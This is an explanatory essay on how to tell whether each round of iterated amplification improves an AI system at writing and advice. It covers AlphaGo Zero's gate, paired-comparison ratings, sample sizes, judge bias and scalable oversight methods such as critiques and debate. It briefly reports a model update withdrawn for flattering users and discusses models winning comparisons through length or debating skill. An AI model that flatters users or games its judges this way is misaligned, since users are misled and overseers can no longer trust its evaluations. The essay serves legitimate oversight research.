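# How to tell whether each step of iterated amplification improves an AI system at writing and advice

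## What a bootstrapping step is, and why games make it easy to check

Iterated amplification is a method for training AI systems on tasks that people can't do well or grade reliably. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, set out the idea in 2016 and later developed it at OpenAI. The method builds a strong system from a weak one in rounds. In each round, a person uses the current system many times to get better answers than it gives in one go, which takes time and money. Developers then train a new, fast system to give those better answers directly, and the new system goes into the next round. Each round is a bootstrapping step, and the system it starts from is the new system's predecessor.

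Iterated amplification was designed for tasks that lack a training signal, meaning a way to tell a system during training how well it is doing. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), by Christiano and Dario Amodei, sorts tasks by where that signal could come from. A computer can count the score in a game of Go, and a person can label a photograph, but nobody can look over a design for a city's transit system, or the whole security of a large computer network, and mark it right or wrong. When nobody can mark the answers, it is also hard to know whether the ninth round of amplification improved on the eighth.

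### Amplification and distillation

Christiano gives the example of a question-answering system, A, that cannot answer whether table salt or table sugar dissolves better in water. A person with access to A can ask it easier questions, such as how to measure solubility and how much of each substance dissolves in a litre of water. A answers these, giving 360 grams for salt and 2 kilograms for sugar. The person compares the two figures and reports that sugar is about six times as soluble. A could supply each fact but had not combined them. The person and the repeated calls to A together make up the amplified system, written A⁺, which can take much longer to run than A. Christiano imagined an A that runs in one second and an A⁺ that takes up to a day.

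In distillation, the developers collect many questions along with A⁺'s answers and train a new system, A′, to predict the answer from the question alone. Given the salt and sugar question, A′ should produce the comparison at once, without the intermediate steps. A′ then replaces A, and a person who makes calls to A′ can answer questions that they couldn't answer with A.

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, turned this into a working training procedure. At first the system's replies are random, so the person can answer only the questions a person could answer unaided. The system learns those easy answers. With their help, the person can answer slightly harder questions, and the system learns those answers too. At every point the amplified system is, in the paper's words, "modestly smarter" than the system working alone. To reduce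 the person's work, the researchers also train a second model to imitate the person's part and produce training examples in large numbers. In their experiments, this second model needed between 6,000 and 24,000 demonstrations per task, while learning the tasks directly from correct answers took tens of millions of examples.

Christiano and colleagues argue that a modest gain is enough for a bootstrapping step. If ten copies working together do 10 percent better than one copy, the single copy still has something to learn from the amplified system. Accepting small gains makes training easier but makes the result harder to check, because the test must be sensitive enough to detect them.

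It also has, in the words of Christiano and colleagues, "no external measure" of a good answer. The standard is implicit in how the person chooses the smaller questions and combines the replies. This is harder to see in the salt and sugar example, because anyone can look up the solubilities. In their longer example, the person compares two transit designs by usefulness, cost and risk, then breaks those down into routes, waiting times and disruption during construction. Eventually somebody has to weigh shorter waits against higher costs, and the answer to that can't be looked up.

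### What "better" has to mean

Christiano defines "better" by writing A ⪰ B when we are at least as happy with A as with B in any situation we think might arise in practice.

This standard is stronger than being better on average. Suppose a new advice system gives better answers than the old one to nine questions in ten, but a worse answer to the tenth, which is about mixing medicines. The new system is clearly better on average, but ⪰ ranks neither system above the other, because we would rather have the old one in some realistic situations and the new one in others. We can weaken the definition by averaging over the situations we expect. The two systems then become comparable, but a system can count as improved while it gets worse at something people care about. Practical tests, including the ones in Go, nearly always use this weaker version.

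Christiano used the ordering to describe how far amplification could go. A system C is reachable from A if A⁺ ⪰ C, or if a chain of such links leads from A to C. Each new system can therefore be no better than the amplified version of the old one, but the definition sets no minimum on how good it must be. A chain in which every system is slightly worse than the one before it would satisfy the definition, so someone has to establish separately whether a given step was an improvement.

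### The two claims inside one step

Establishing that a step improved the system means checking that the amplified system, A⁺, is better than A, and that the distilled system, A′, keeps enough of the gain to be better than A as well. Either can fail without the other. Several copies of a writing system, each contributing suggestions, might produce a more muddled story than one copy would have written alone, and distillation might then reproduce the same flaws. Or the amplified system might give better-reasoned advice, while the distilled one picks up only the confident tone.

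Christiano and colleagues measured the two systems separately, on toy problems with known answers. One problem starts from a table that sends each of 64 items to another item, and asks where an item ends up after the table has acted on it many times. There is a neat way to split this. To find where an item lands after 32 moves, find where it lands after 16, then ask the same question again from there. The distilled system was always less accurate than the amplified system it was imitating. The amplified system had losses of its own. On problems of a given depth it did slightly worse than the distilled system did on problems one level shallower, because one correct answer depends on several correct smaller ones. (If a system gets 95 percent of the 16-move questions right, and its errors are independent, it will get two in a row right only about 90 percent of the time.)

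Neither loss stopped the system from improving. Across five toy tasks, the procedure learned almost as quickly as ordinary training on the correct answers. This is good evidence that the loop can work under generous conditions. A hand-written program played the human's part, so every problem was split correctly. The program also received the true answer to every basic question, such as where the table sends one particular item. Christiano and colleagues say the experiments leave open whether people can split up messy real-world tasks, and it is not obvious what the equivalent basic facts would be for a short story.

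### AlphaGo Zero's gate

Go offers a much larger demonstration of the same loop. Christiano pointed out in *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (2019), a post first published in October 2017, that DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero already alternates between amplification and distillation. Given a board position, its neural network estimates a probability for each possible move and who will win. The amplification step is a search of 1,600 simulated continuations, guided by the network. The program plays the move selected by this search rather than simply the one to which the network gave the highest probability. DeepMind then trained the network to predict the search's choices and the eventual winner, which is the distillation step.

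*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) reports Elo ratings of 5,185 for the finished program with search and 3,055 for its network alone. On the Elo scale, a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. Without search, the network was slightly weaker than the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the European champion two years earlier. The scheme can therefore succeed even when the distilled network is more than 2,000 points weaker than the amplified player, because the network only has to make the next search stronger.

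DeepMind used a gate to check whether training had improved the network. A gate is a rule that accepts a new version only if it passes a set test against an older one. After every 1,000 training steps, Silver and colleagues had the current network play 400 games against the best network so far. If it won more than 55 percent of them, or at least 221, it became the new best player. The margin was meant to prevent a network from being promoted by luck. The new best player then generated the next batch of 25,000 training games and became the opponent that the next candidate had to beat.

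Both sides in these matches used the full search, so the gate compared one amplified player with another. It tested whether the new network is a better foundation for the same search than the old network was, which is what the next round of training depends on. Strictly speaking, this tests neither of the two claims above. But the other comparisons, search against bare network and new bare network against old, were also easy to run, because any two Go players can play each other and the matches need only computer time.

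DeepMind soon dropped the requirement that a new version beat the previous one before generating training games. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaZero, a more general program that also learned chess and shogi (Japanese chess). AlphaZero had a single network, which the team updated continually, and the latest version always generated the training games. In a 100-game Go match, AlphaZero beat an AlphaGo Zero that had trained for three days by 60 games to 40.

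The match shows that this kind of training can make progress without a test between one version and the next, in a domain where every training game ends in a win, a loss or a draw and the network learns from that result. Silver, Hubert and colleagues also kept plotting the program's Elo rating during training, so they would almost certainly have noticed a long decline. The match doesn't quite show that the gate was pointless, because they had changed other things too, including how the program handled the symmetries of the board, and nobody ran the same program with and without the gate.

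### What a finished game supplies

Commenting on Christiano's post on the forum LessWrong, Charlie Steiner wrote that search works as amplification in Go partly because "eventually someone actually wins the game", which keeps the network's move predictions from drifting away from reality. Christiano agreed that AlphaGo Zero is in a real sense "better-grounded" than iterated amplification in general, and more likely to be stable. He added that this was part of the reason for the toy experiments.

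Steiner acknowledged that he had misread part of the proposal. He had not realised that splitting a task into smaller tasks was the counterpart of the search tree, and once he did, he thought the analogy with Go was much tighter. His point about winning still held. Another commenter, Gurkenglas, objected that amplification is also grounded, because at the bottom of the chain a person answers without any help from A. Steiner agreed that this was true of collecting training data, but not of amplification itself. Someone wins a simulated game of Go even if both players make bad or random moves, but A gets no such signal during amplification.

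Steiner made this argument in a comment thread and gave no data, but the details of the Go program support it. A Go player scores a point for each position occupied or surrounded, and White receives a bonus, usually 7.5 points, for moving second. The half point prevents ties. The usual human scoring methods can fail when play stops before the borders between territories are settled, as often happens between two beginners. Silver and colleagues therefore trained the program with a variant of the rules that gives a definite result on any board, and they cut off games at 722 moves. Every game had a winner, even when the network was untrained and played at random, so it could learn from the results from the start.

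No rule picks a winner between two bad answers about whether to leave a job, and a story doesn't end with a score. Advice does have consequences, but they tend to come late. Christiano and colleagues put the delay at ten years for the design of a transit system, and even then nobody can see how the rejected design would have done.

In AlphaGo Zero's gate, each candidate played against the current best player, which answered every move and could exploit weak ones. Every candidate faced the same opponent until one of them replaced it. A developer can compare a new system's story with its predecessor's, but a reader has to find the flaws in the new story because the old one can't respond to it.

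A reader comparing two stories also has no rule for deciding which is better. If two people disagree about who won a finished Go game, they can settle it by recounting the board under the same rules, but readers who disagree about the stories have no equivalent way to settle it.

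## The view that head-to-head comparison is enough

On the simplest view, a developer can confirm improvement in writing and advice without an objective score like the one in Go. The developer gives the new system and its predecessor the same prompt, and a judge picks the better output without knowing which system wrote which. The judge's choice is treated as the result of a game. A few hundred prompts give a win rate, and the developer can then accept the new system only if that rate passes a threshold, as DeepMind did in Go.

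On this view, judges make mistakes but favor the better system more often than not, as game results do, so enough comparisons will show which system is better. A single Go game between two close opponents is also a noisy measure of strength, and DeepMind dealt with that by playing 400 games.

### Choosing instead of scoring

Marks out of ten, the obvious alternative to paired comparison, are only comparable if judges use the scale the same way every time. Two readers can give the same story a seven and a five, and someone who gave last year's best story a nine has little room left for this year's. In a paired comparison, the judge only has to put the two stories in order, and a harsh reader is harsh on both, so the harshness cancels out.

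Language models have trouble giving marks too. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) had a model mark answers out of five, then checked how often the marks put two answers in the same order as people did. The marks agreed with the human rankings on 65.1 percent of pairs when the prompt told the model to add a point for each good quality, but on only 26.6 percent when the prompt described five grades of quality.

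A judge who only has to choose between two outputs also doesn't need a definition of quality. Someone choosing between two transit designs can weigh shorter waits against higher costs without writing down how. Most people could choose between two letters of condolence, even though few could write a marking scheme for such letters.

Head-to-head comparisons also remain informative as systems improve, because a developer can always replace a beaten opponent with a stronger one. A test with right answers stops being informative once every system gets nearly all of them.

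### From choices to a rating

In 1927 the American psychologist Louis Thurstone showed how to build a scale from choices like these. He assumed that the strength of the impression an item makes varies from one occasion to the next, and that a judge picks whichever item makes the stronger impression at that moment. Nearly everyone chooses the same item when two are far apart, and the choices split more evenly as the items get closer. The split therefore measures the distance between them, even for a quality that can't be measured directly, such as the seriousness of crimes.

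The mathematician Ernst Zermelo worked out a close relative of this method for chess tournaments in 1929, and the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry arrived at the same formula in 1952. The Bradley–Terry model gives each system i a single strength, θᵢ, and derives every win rate from the difference between two strengths:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − θⱼ))

If i and j are equally strong, each wins 50 percent of the time. The odds that i wins are e^(θᵢ − θⱼ), so odds multiply along a chain of comparisons. If each version of a writing system beats its predecessor at odds of three to two, the third version should beat the first at nine to four, or 69 percent of the time. The model predicts this figure before anyone has compared the two directly.

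Chess players know the same curve in other units. Arpad Elo, a physicist, devised the rating system that the United States Chess Federation adopted in 1960, and in its usual modern form the formula is

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^−(Rᵢ − Rⱼ)/400)

One unit of θ is about 174 Elo points. A 55 percent win rate is a lead of about 35 points.

Maximum likelihood estimates the strengths from recorded choices by finding the values that make those choices most probable. If wᵢⱼ is the number of times i beat j, this means maximising the sum of wᵢⱼ × ln P(i beats j) over all pairs. At the maximum, each system's expected number of wins equals its actual number. A computer can find the maximum by starting with equal strengths, raising the strength of every system that won more than expected, lowering the others, and repeating until the totals match.

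Suppose that readers make 100 comparisons between each pair of three versions, and the later version wins 60 to 40 every time. No set of strengths reproduces all three results, because two leads of three to two ought to add up to 69 wins for the third version against the first. The fit settles on 47 Elo points between neighbours. This gives the third version 57 expected wins against the second and 63 against the first, for a total of 120, which is what it had. (If the first version had beaten the third, the procedure would still have returned three numbers, so a tidy rating doesn't rule out cycles.)

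Only differences in strength matter, so one point on the scale has to be fixed. The natural choice is the strength of an anchor, an old version that never changes. The comparisons also have to connect all the systems, directly or through intermediaries. If a system has won every comparison, maximum likelihood gives it an infinite strength, so a new system needs opponents that can sometimes beat it.

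Public chatbot leaderboards use this arithmetic. On Chatbot Arena, which researchers at Berkeley launched in 2023, a visitor types any prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models, and votes for one. The site collected more than two million votes on over 150 models in its first year. Visitors didn't have to say what makes an answer good, and a new model could get a rating without being compared with every older one.

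### Ties

Judges often find two answers equally good, but the formulas above allow only a winner and a loser. A developer can drop the ties, count each tie as half a win for each side, or add a third outcome to the model. In a version the statistician Roger Davidson published in 1970, the probabilities that i wins, that j wins and that they tie are proportional to πᵢ, πⱼ and ν√(πᵢπⱼ). Here π is e^θ, and ν is larger when judges call ties more readily.

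How ties are counted can greatly change a result. In 2017 AlphaZero played the champion chess program Stockfish and had 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses. *Truth from zero* (2017), an article on the match, scores it 64 to 36, counting each draw as half a point as is usual in chess, and notes that this is a lead of only about 100 Elo points. If the draws are excluded, AlphaZero won every remaining game and its Elo lead is infinite.

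### Experts comparing professional work

OpenAI has used paired comparison on professional work that takes people hours or days. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, written by people with an average of 14 years' experience. One task asks for a one-page stage plan for a touring band, with every microphone and monitor labelled. For a subset of 220 tasks, experts in the relevant occupation saw the request and ranked two or more unlabelled pieces of finished work, one of them by a human professional. Each comparison took over an hour on average.

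The best model in the original test, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the human professional in 47.6 percent of comparisons. In April 2026 OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* gave GPT-5.5 a score of 84.9 percent on the same measure. Both figures count a tie as a full success, so if experts called a tie in a fifth of comparisons, a model exactly as good as the professionals would score 60 percent, not 50. For this or a similar reason, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, lets readers switch between this measure and the plain win rate.

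The experts also explained that they liked Claude's layout and formatting, while GPT-5 was better at following instructions and calculating correctly. A single win rate combines these qualities according to how much the experts care about each. A defender of paired comparison would say that this is the reason to ask experts. Patwardhan and colleagues removed model names from the files to blind the experts, but the outputs still contained clues. OpenAI's models used a lot of dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes referred to itself as Grok.

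Two experts who judged the same pair agreed 71 percent of the time. If there are no ties and the chance that an expert sides with the majority is the same for every pair, that chance is about 82 percent. A system whose work most experts prefer on 60 percent of tasks would then win only about 56 percent of comparisons, and detecting its lead would take more than twice as many comparisons as it would if experts always sided with the majority. This judge noise shrinks a real difference but can't reverse it, so collecting more judgments can make up for it. More judgments don't correct judge bias.

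When models beat the professionals most of the time, comparison with professionals no longer separates the models. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* instead compares models with one another on the same tasks. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, each model does the 220 tasks once, a panel of judges compares the results in pairs, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash is fixed at 1600 points to anchor the scale. In late November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 1866 ± 26 points. The next two models had 1857 and 1856, too close to rank the three.

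The same list does separate some versions from their predecessors. At their highest effort settings, Claude Fable 5.2 had 1830 points and Fable 5.1 had 1767. Their margins of error, 27 and 18 points, are small enough that the two ranges don't overlap, and a 63-point lead corresponds to a win rate of 59 percent. If we trust the panel, Artificial Analysis can therefore say that the new version beats the old one at work such as spreadsheets and stage plans, as DeepMind could say of Go using its gate.

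### How many comparisons a small gain takes

Iterated amplification relies on modest gains, so the test has to detect them. The usual standard has two parts. A system equal to its predecessor should have only a 5 percent chance of looking different, and a system with true win rate p should have an 80 percent chance of showing it. The number of independent comparisons this takes is

n = [(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5)]²

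The gap p − 0.5 is squared in the denominator, so halving it roughly quadruples the number of comparisons needed. The last column below applies AlphaGo Zero's rule for accepting a new version, which requires at least 221 wins in 400 games.

| True win rate | Elo lead | Comparisons needed | Chance of passing the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | – | 2% |
| 51% | 7 | 19,600 | 5% |
| 52% | 14 | 4,900 | 11% |
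| 55% | 35 | 780 | 48% |
| 60% | 70 | 190 | 98% |

A system equal to the current best passes about one time in fifty. Its expected score is 200 wins, with a standard deviation of 10, and 221 is a little over two standard deviations higher. The gate was therefore good at rejecting a single equal candidate, but a developer who submits fifty of them has a 64 percent chance of seeing at least one promoted.

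The gate also rejected many candidates that were real improvements. A candidate that truly wins 55 percent of games fails slightly more often than it passes, and one that wins 52 percent fails nine times in ten. This was workable for DeepMind because a new candidate came along after every 1,000 training steps, and gains accumulated until a candidate passed. If each comparison takes an expert an hour, the comparisons in the 52 percent row would take one person about two and a half years of full-time work. Developers can reduce the number of comparisons somewhat by testing only for improvement and not for decline, which lowers the 55 percent row from 780 to about 620.

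### Several judgments on one prompt

These figures assume that every comparison is independent, but developers rarely have enough prompts for that. Patwardhan and colleagues ran each model three times on each task and had three experts grade every result. This gave nine comparisons per task and 1,980 per model, but these provide less information than 1,980 independent comparisons would.

If a prompt asks for a sonnet and the new system is bad at rhyme, the old system will probably win all nine comparisons, and the last eight will add little to the first. The correlation between judgments on the same prompt, ρ, measures this overlap. With m judgments per prompt, the effective number of comparisons is the actual number divided by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. If ρ were 0.3, the 1,980 comparisons would be equivalent to about 580 independent ones, too few to detect a 55 percent win rate reliably.

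Hiring more graders doesn't fix this. With 220 prompts and ρ at 0.3, even an unlimited number of judgments per prompt gives only as much information as about 730 independent ones. A developer trying to detect a gain of one or two percentage points has to write new prompts.

A simple correction is to average the results within each prompt and treat the 220 averages as the data. The standard error of the win rate is then the standard deviation of those averages divided by the square root of 220. An alternative is the bootstrap, in which a computer draws prompts at random with replacement, keeps all the judgments on each prompt together, and recalculates the win rate, repeating this thousands of times to see how much the win rate varies. If a few graders made most of the judgments, their individual tastes create the same problem, and the developer has to allow for that as well.

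OpenAI reported a GDPval score of 83.0 percent for GPT-5.4, 1.9 points below its successor's. If OpenAI again used nine comparisons on each of 220 tasks, and all were independent, the gap would be about 1.6 standard errors, short of the usual threshold of 1.96. Clustering of comparisons by task would weaken the evidence further, although using the same tasks for both models helps. Comparing the two models' work directly would be a better test than comparing each separately with the work of human professionals.

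### Stopping as soon as the evidence suffices

Checking the results repeatedly and stopping once the new system is clearly ahead saves money on expert comparisons, but it makes false positives more likely unless the test corrects for the repeated checks. An ordinary test has a 5 percent chance of finding a difference between equal systems. If the developer checks ten times at regular intervals and stops at the first significant result, that chance rises to about 19 percent.

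West, Maire and colleagues (2019), in *Improved Reinforcement Learning with Curriculum*, built a gate that uses a version of this compromise. In one of their experiments with board games, the new network played the best previous network until a 95 percent confidence interval for its win rate lay entirely above or below 50 percent. If the interval still included 50 percent once it was less than 10 percentage points wide, which takes around 400 games, they kept the old network. They acknowledged that this doesn't give exactly 95 percent confidence, but considered it precise enough for choosing which network should generate training games.

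They also measured their players against a fixed opponent. In runs without a gate, a player of the chess variant Racing Kings got worse for a while before recovering, and its win rate against a fixed Stockfish program showed the drop. A developer of a writing system could likewise compare each new version with a fixed one.

The sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, lets a developer check the results after every comparison without inflating the error rate. The developer first fixes two hypotheses, for example that the new system wins 50 percent of comparisons or 55 percent. A win is slightly more probable under the second hypothesis, so it adds ln(0.55/0.50), or 0.095, to a running total, while a loss is less probable and subtracts 0.105. The developer accepts the new system if the total reaches ln(0.80/0.05), or 2.77, and rejects it if the total falls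 to ln(0.20/0.95), or −1.56. With these limits, a new system that is only as good as the old one has about a 5 percent chance of being accepted, and one that wins 55 percent of comparisons has about an 80 percent chance.

Fifteen losses or thirty wins in a row would end the trial. On average, it takes about 270 comparisons when the systems are equal and 380 when the new one wins 55 percent of the time, compared with 620 for a fixed-size test with the same error rates. The average is highest, at about 430, when the new system's true win rate is halfway between 50 and 55 percent, though individual trials can run well past 620.

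Stockfish's developers use a generalised form of this test, described in *Statistical Methods and Algorithms in Fishtest*, to decide whether a change makes the program stronger. Their testing system, Fishtest, spreads games over many contributors' computers and scores them in pairs. A pair has five possible results, from two losses to two wins, and scoring by pair takes considerably fewer games than scoring each game separately. This is partly because some opening positions favour one side, and having the players swap colours within a pair cancels most of that advantage. Fishtest also checks statistically for contributors whose results differ suspiciously from everyone else's.

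Much of this carries over to text. A judge may favour whichever answer comes first, so a developer can show each pair in both orders and count the two choices as one result. The check on contributors would catch a grader who clicks through without reading. When several judgments share a prompt, the developer has to update the total once per prompt instead of once per judgment, because otherwise the test treats nine correlated judgments as nine independent pieces of evidence and stops too soon.

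### Self-Rewarding Language Models

Yuan and colleagues, at Meta and New York University, used paired comparison to check a loop much like iterated amplification. They made the first version, M1, by training Llama 2 70B, now a very old model, on 3,200 human-written examples of good answers and 1,630 examples of how to score answers out of five.

M1 then wrote four answers to each of several thousand new prompts and marked each answer three times. The researchers averaged the marks, paired the best answer with the worst, and discarded pairs with equal marks. They produced M2 by training M1 on 3,964 of these pairs to prefer the better answer, using direct preference optimisation. They then repeated the procedure with M2, training it on 6,942 pairs to produce M3. Writing four answers and selecting among them is the amplification step of iterated amplification, and the training is the distillation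 step.

Yuan and colleagues also used something close to a gate within each round. They saved a checkpoint every 200 training steps and had Claude 2, another company's model, compare its answers to 253 prompts with those of the previous checkpoint. These comparisons helped them decide when to stop training.

For the main test, GPT-4 compared the versions on 256 other prompts. It judged each pair in both orders, and the researchers recorded a tie if its choice changed. The baseline is the same Llama model trained only on the human-written answers. The Elo column counts each tie as half a win.

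| Match | First wins | Second wins | Ties | Elo lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 against baseline | 30.5% | 30.9% | 38.6% | −1 |
| M2 against M1 | 55.5% | 11.7% | 32.8% | 163 |
| M3 against M2 | 47.7% | 12.5% | 39.8% | 128 |
| M3 against baseline | 62.5% | 9.8% | 27.7% | 204 |

The gains are far too large to be due to chance, and both M2 and M3 would easily pass AlphaGo Zero's gate. On AlpacaEval 2, a leaderboard on which GPT-4 compares a model's answers with GPT-4 Turbo's, the win rate rose from 9.9 percent for M1 to 15.4 percent for M2 and 20.4 percent for M3. The researchers also compared each version with the baseline themselves on 50 prompts, working blind with three judges at a time, and later versions had larger leads. The model also became a better judge, agreeing with human rankings on 78.7 percent of pairs as M1 and 81.7 percent as M3.

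Answers also got much longer, from an average of 1,092 characters for M1 to 1,552 for M2 and 2,552 for M3. Yuan and colleagues point out that judges are known to rate longer answers more highly, and that this may account for part of the gain. Their test can't show whether the longer answers were more useful or whether training made the model write more because longer answers win comparisons. The model that marked the training answers and the model that judged the final match could easily share a preference for length, and comparing ten times as many prompts would only give a more precise result with the same bias.

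Tests with known answers give some reason for suspicion, because a version that beats its predecessor 48 to 12 can still get slightly worse on them. Between M1 and M3, accuracy fell from 60.3 to 57.7 percent on school mathematics problems, from 57.5 to 53.1 on science questions, and from 35.5 to 31.9 on factual questions that people typed into a search engine. Scores on a broad exam of academic knowledge did not change. Yuan and colleagues describe these abilities as roughly maintained, which is fair given that the training hardly touched them.

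The rating scale didn't fit these results perfectly either. Adding the leads of 163 and 128 points puts M3 about 290 points above M1, which was level with the baseline. But M3's lead in the direct match was only 204. Each estimate is uncertain by nearly 40 points either way, so chance may explain part of the difference. A developer who reported only the sum of the steps could not have noticed it.

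Yuan and colleagues called their results preliminary and expected the improvement to level off. Later in 2024, several of them reported that it levelled off quickly, and blamed the procedure for training the model to answer but not to judge. They added a stage in which the model judges its own judgments, and chose training pairs to limit the length of answers. That year AlpacaEval's developers introduced a corrected win rate, which estimates what the judge would have chosen if both answers had been equally long. Such a correction works for a bias that is already known and measurable.

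### What the judge is asked

*When AI Gives Advice* (Kumar, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) suggests that developers who use paired comparison still partly define quality through the question they ask the judge, even though the method is supposed to spare them from defining it.

Kumar and colleagues took 50 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask for help with self-discipline. For each post they collected the top-rated comment and another well-rated one, then had GPT-4o and its successor, GPT-5, each write a reply. The judges were 161 teachers, therapists, personal trainers, careers coaches and human resources staff. Each judge saw two posts with four unlabelled replies apiece. They first rated every reply from 1 to 7 on six statements about things such as effectiveness, clarity, and whether the reply aimed to please more than to guide. Then they ranked the four replies twice, once for overall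 effectiveness and once for how much they would benefit the poster over several months.

Both models beat the human comments on all six ratings and in both rankings. Judges rated GPT-4o slightly higher than its successor, GPT-5, on almost everything, but its replies seemed a little more eager to please. (OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it was too flattering.) The two models ranked about equally for overall effectiveness, and GPT-4o ranked higher for long-term benefit, though not by a statistically significant margin.

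Kumar and colleagues conclude that progress on general benchmarks doesn't necessarily make a model better at advice. Their study is good evidence that GPT-5 was not a large improvement here, but weaker evidence that the two models are equal. Each judge compared the models twice for each question, for a total of 322 comparisons across all judges. By the formula above, that many comparisons can reliably detect a win rate of about 58 percent. About six judges saw each post, so some of the differences might rest on fewer than fifty posts' worth of independent evidence.

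In a second experiment, the ranking changed more clearly with the criterion. Kumar and colleagues had a language model revise the top Reddit comments and the GPT-4o replies for 25 of the posts, both with and without suggestions from the first group of judges. A new group of 49 people ranked the four revised versions. The human comment revised without suggestions ranked first for overall effectiveness, but the GPT-4o reply revised without suggestions ranked first for long-term benefit.

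Length may also have affected the results here. The original Reddit comments averaged 113 words and the winning revisions 317, while the revisions that used the judges' suggestions averaged 120 and came last in both rankings. The researchers left the lengths unmatched because they wanted to compare revisions as people would use them.

The judges in the second experiment saw the same four replies both times, and only the question changed. A developer using these judgments to decide which version to promote would have promoted one version by asking which reply was most effective overall, and a different version by asking which would help most over the next few months.

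## The view that the judge must improve along with the system

Asking a better question only helps if the judge can tell the two answers apart. As advice systems get stronger, an unaided person may miss the differences between their answers, such as a tax error in an otherwise sensible plan. Suppose a fully informed judge would prefer the new system's advice 60 percent of the time, but an ordinary judge notices the difference in only one pair out of five and guesses on the rest. The measured win rate is then 52 percent, and detecting the improvement takes about 4,900 comparisons instead of the 190 needed with the fully informed judge. The problem is worse if the judge picks the longer or more confident answer instead of guessing at random, because more comparisons can't correct that bias.

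Christiano and others therefore propose that the judge should improve along with the system. In iterated amplification, a person already produces the training answers with the current system's help, and the two can also judge together. Each version that passes then helps to judge the next. Jan Leike, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, described the goal in the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* (2023) as having machines do the mental work of evaluation so that people can concentrate on expressing their preferences.

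### Evaluating and producing

Leike argues that evaluating something is usually easier than producing it. Most people can see who is winning a tennis match without being able to play at that level, and smartphone buyers can work out which phone they prefer without being able to build one. A programmer who is shown a faulty line of code and an input that makes it fail can confirm the bug much more easily than they could have found it.

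In the discussion, Leike acknowledged exceptions to the principle from cryptography. Encrypting a message is much easier than breaking the encryption, and writing your own signature is easier than telling whether a scribble is genuine. A member of the audience replied that digital signatures are the opposite, because anyone can verify one but only the holder of a secret key can produce it. Leike thought what mattered was whether the principle holds for the tasks we care about.

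Smartphone buyers can easily tell which screen they like, but most have no idea whether the phone keeps their messages private. Similarly, people can judge whether pension advice is clear and kind more easily than whether its figures are right.

Where evaluating work is easier than producing it, a person may be able to judge a system somewhat more capable than they are, but a system that keeps improving will eventually exceed what they can judge. Leike's solution is to build up help in levels. People judge the first set of tasks alone, an assistant trained on those tasks helps them judge harder ones, and an assistant trained on the harder ones helps with the next set. At higher levels, the assistant has to do work that people can't check directly, which makes it hard to know when to trust it. Leike called this a core open problem.

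### How help reaches the judge

Suppose a nurse asks an advice system whether to leave the hospital and retrain as a programmer. She has £24,000 in savings, spends £1,500 a month and is exhausted by night shifts. She mentions in passing that if she resigns this year, she must repay £4,000 for a course her employer funded. The old version tells her to keep her job and study in the evenings. The new version recommends a nine-month full-time course costing £9,000 and gives her a monthly budget. A careers coach prefers the new answer because it is more specific.

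The simplest help is a written critique of each answer. An assistant might point out that the budget leaves out the £4,000 repayment and that the evening plan doesn't account for the night shifts. The coach can confirm both points by rereading the nurse's message, but still decides how much each one matters.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested critiques on programming problems and visual logic puzzles. A strong model proposed a solution, a second copy of that model gave reasons for agreeing or disagreeing, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The judge scored 7 to 16 points higher in three of five pairings of models when it saw the critique as well as the proposer's defence. The score averages the judge's performance on correct and incorrect solutions. Nearly all of the benefit came from the first critique, and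 further rounds of argument made no measurable difference.

In the other two pairings, the critic made no difference. It was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the solution less often when it had a critique to rely on. The coach would make the same mistake by accepting the critique without rereading the nurse's message. Elasky and colleagues say their findings have yet to be tested on tasks such as creative writing.

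If the critique is hard to assess, the judge can ask for a critique of the critique. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) suggests that this moves a person's attention from details to more general principles, which may be easier to judge. Here, a second critique might argue that the repayment is a reason to delay the plan rather than reject it.

Splitting the question into parts can also help. The coach could ask separately whether the nurse can afford each plan, how likely each is to lead to a job, and how easily she could change her mind. An assistant works out that nine months of living costs come to £13,500. With the course fee, the full-time plan uses £22,500 of her savings and leaves £1,500, so the repayment would put her £2,500 short. The coach then has to weigh that shortfall against another year of night shifts. The method can also fail if nobody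 asks the right smaller question, such as when the repayment obligation ends. The coach might then reject a plan that would work if the nurse waited until January.

In *J-Zero*, Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026) measured whether splitting a task up improves a small model's answers. One copy of the model invented tasks and divided them into parts, another answered the parts, and the first combined the results. Claude Opus 4.8 then compared the combined answers with answers written in one go. It preferred the combined answers 21.1 percent of the time in the first round of training, more than half the time from the fourth round onward, and later about 70 to 80 percent of the time. If Claude's judgments are right, amplification at first made the answers worse, because the model wasn't yet good enough at answering the parts.

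In a debate, the old and new versions each defend their own answer and attack the other's. The old version would raise the repayment, the new one might reply that the nurse could start in January, and the coach could ask either for evidence. Debate gives advice an opponent that can exploit a weak move, as in Go. But a version could also win by being better at debating. To distinguish better advice from better debating, a developer could run each debate twice, with the versions swapping answers the second time.

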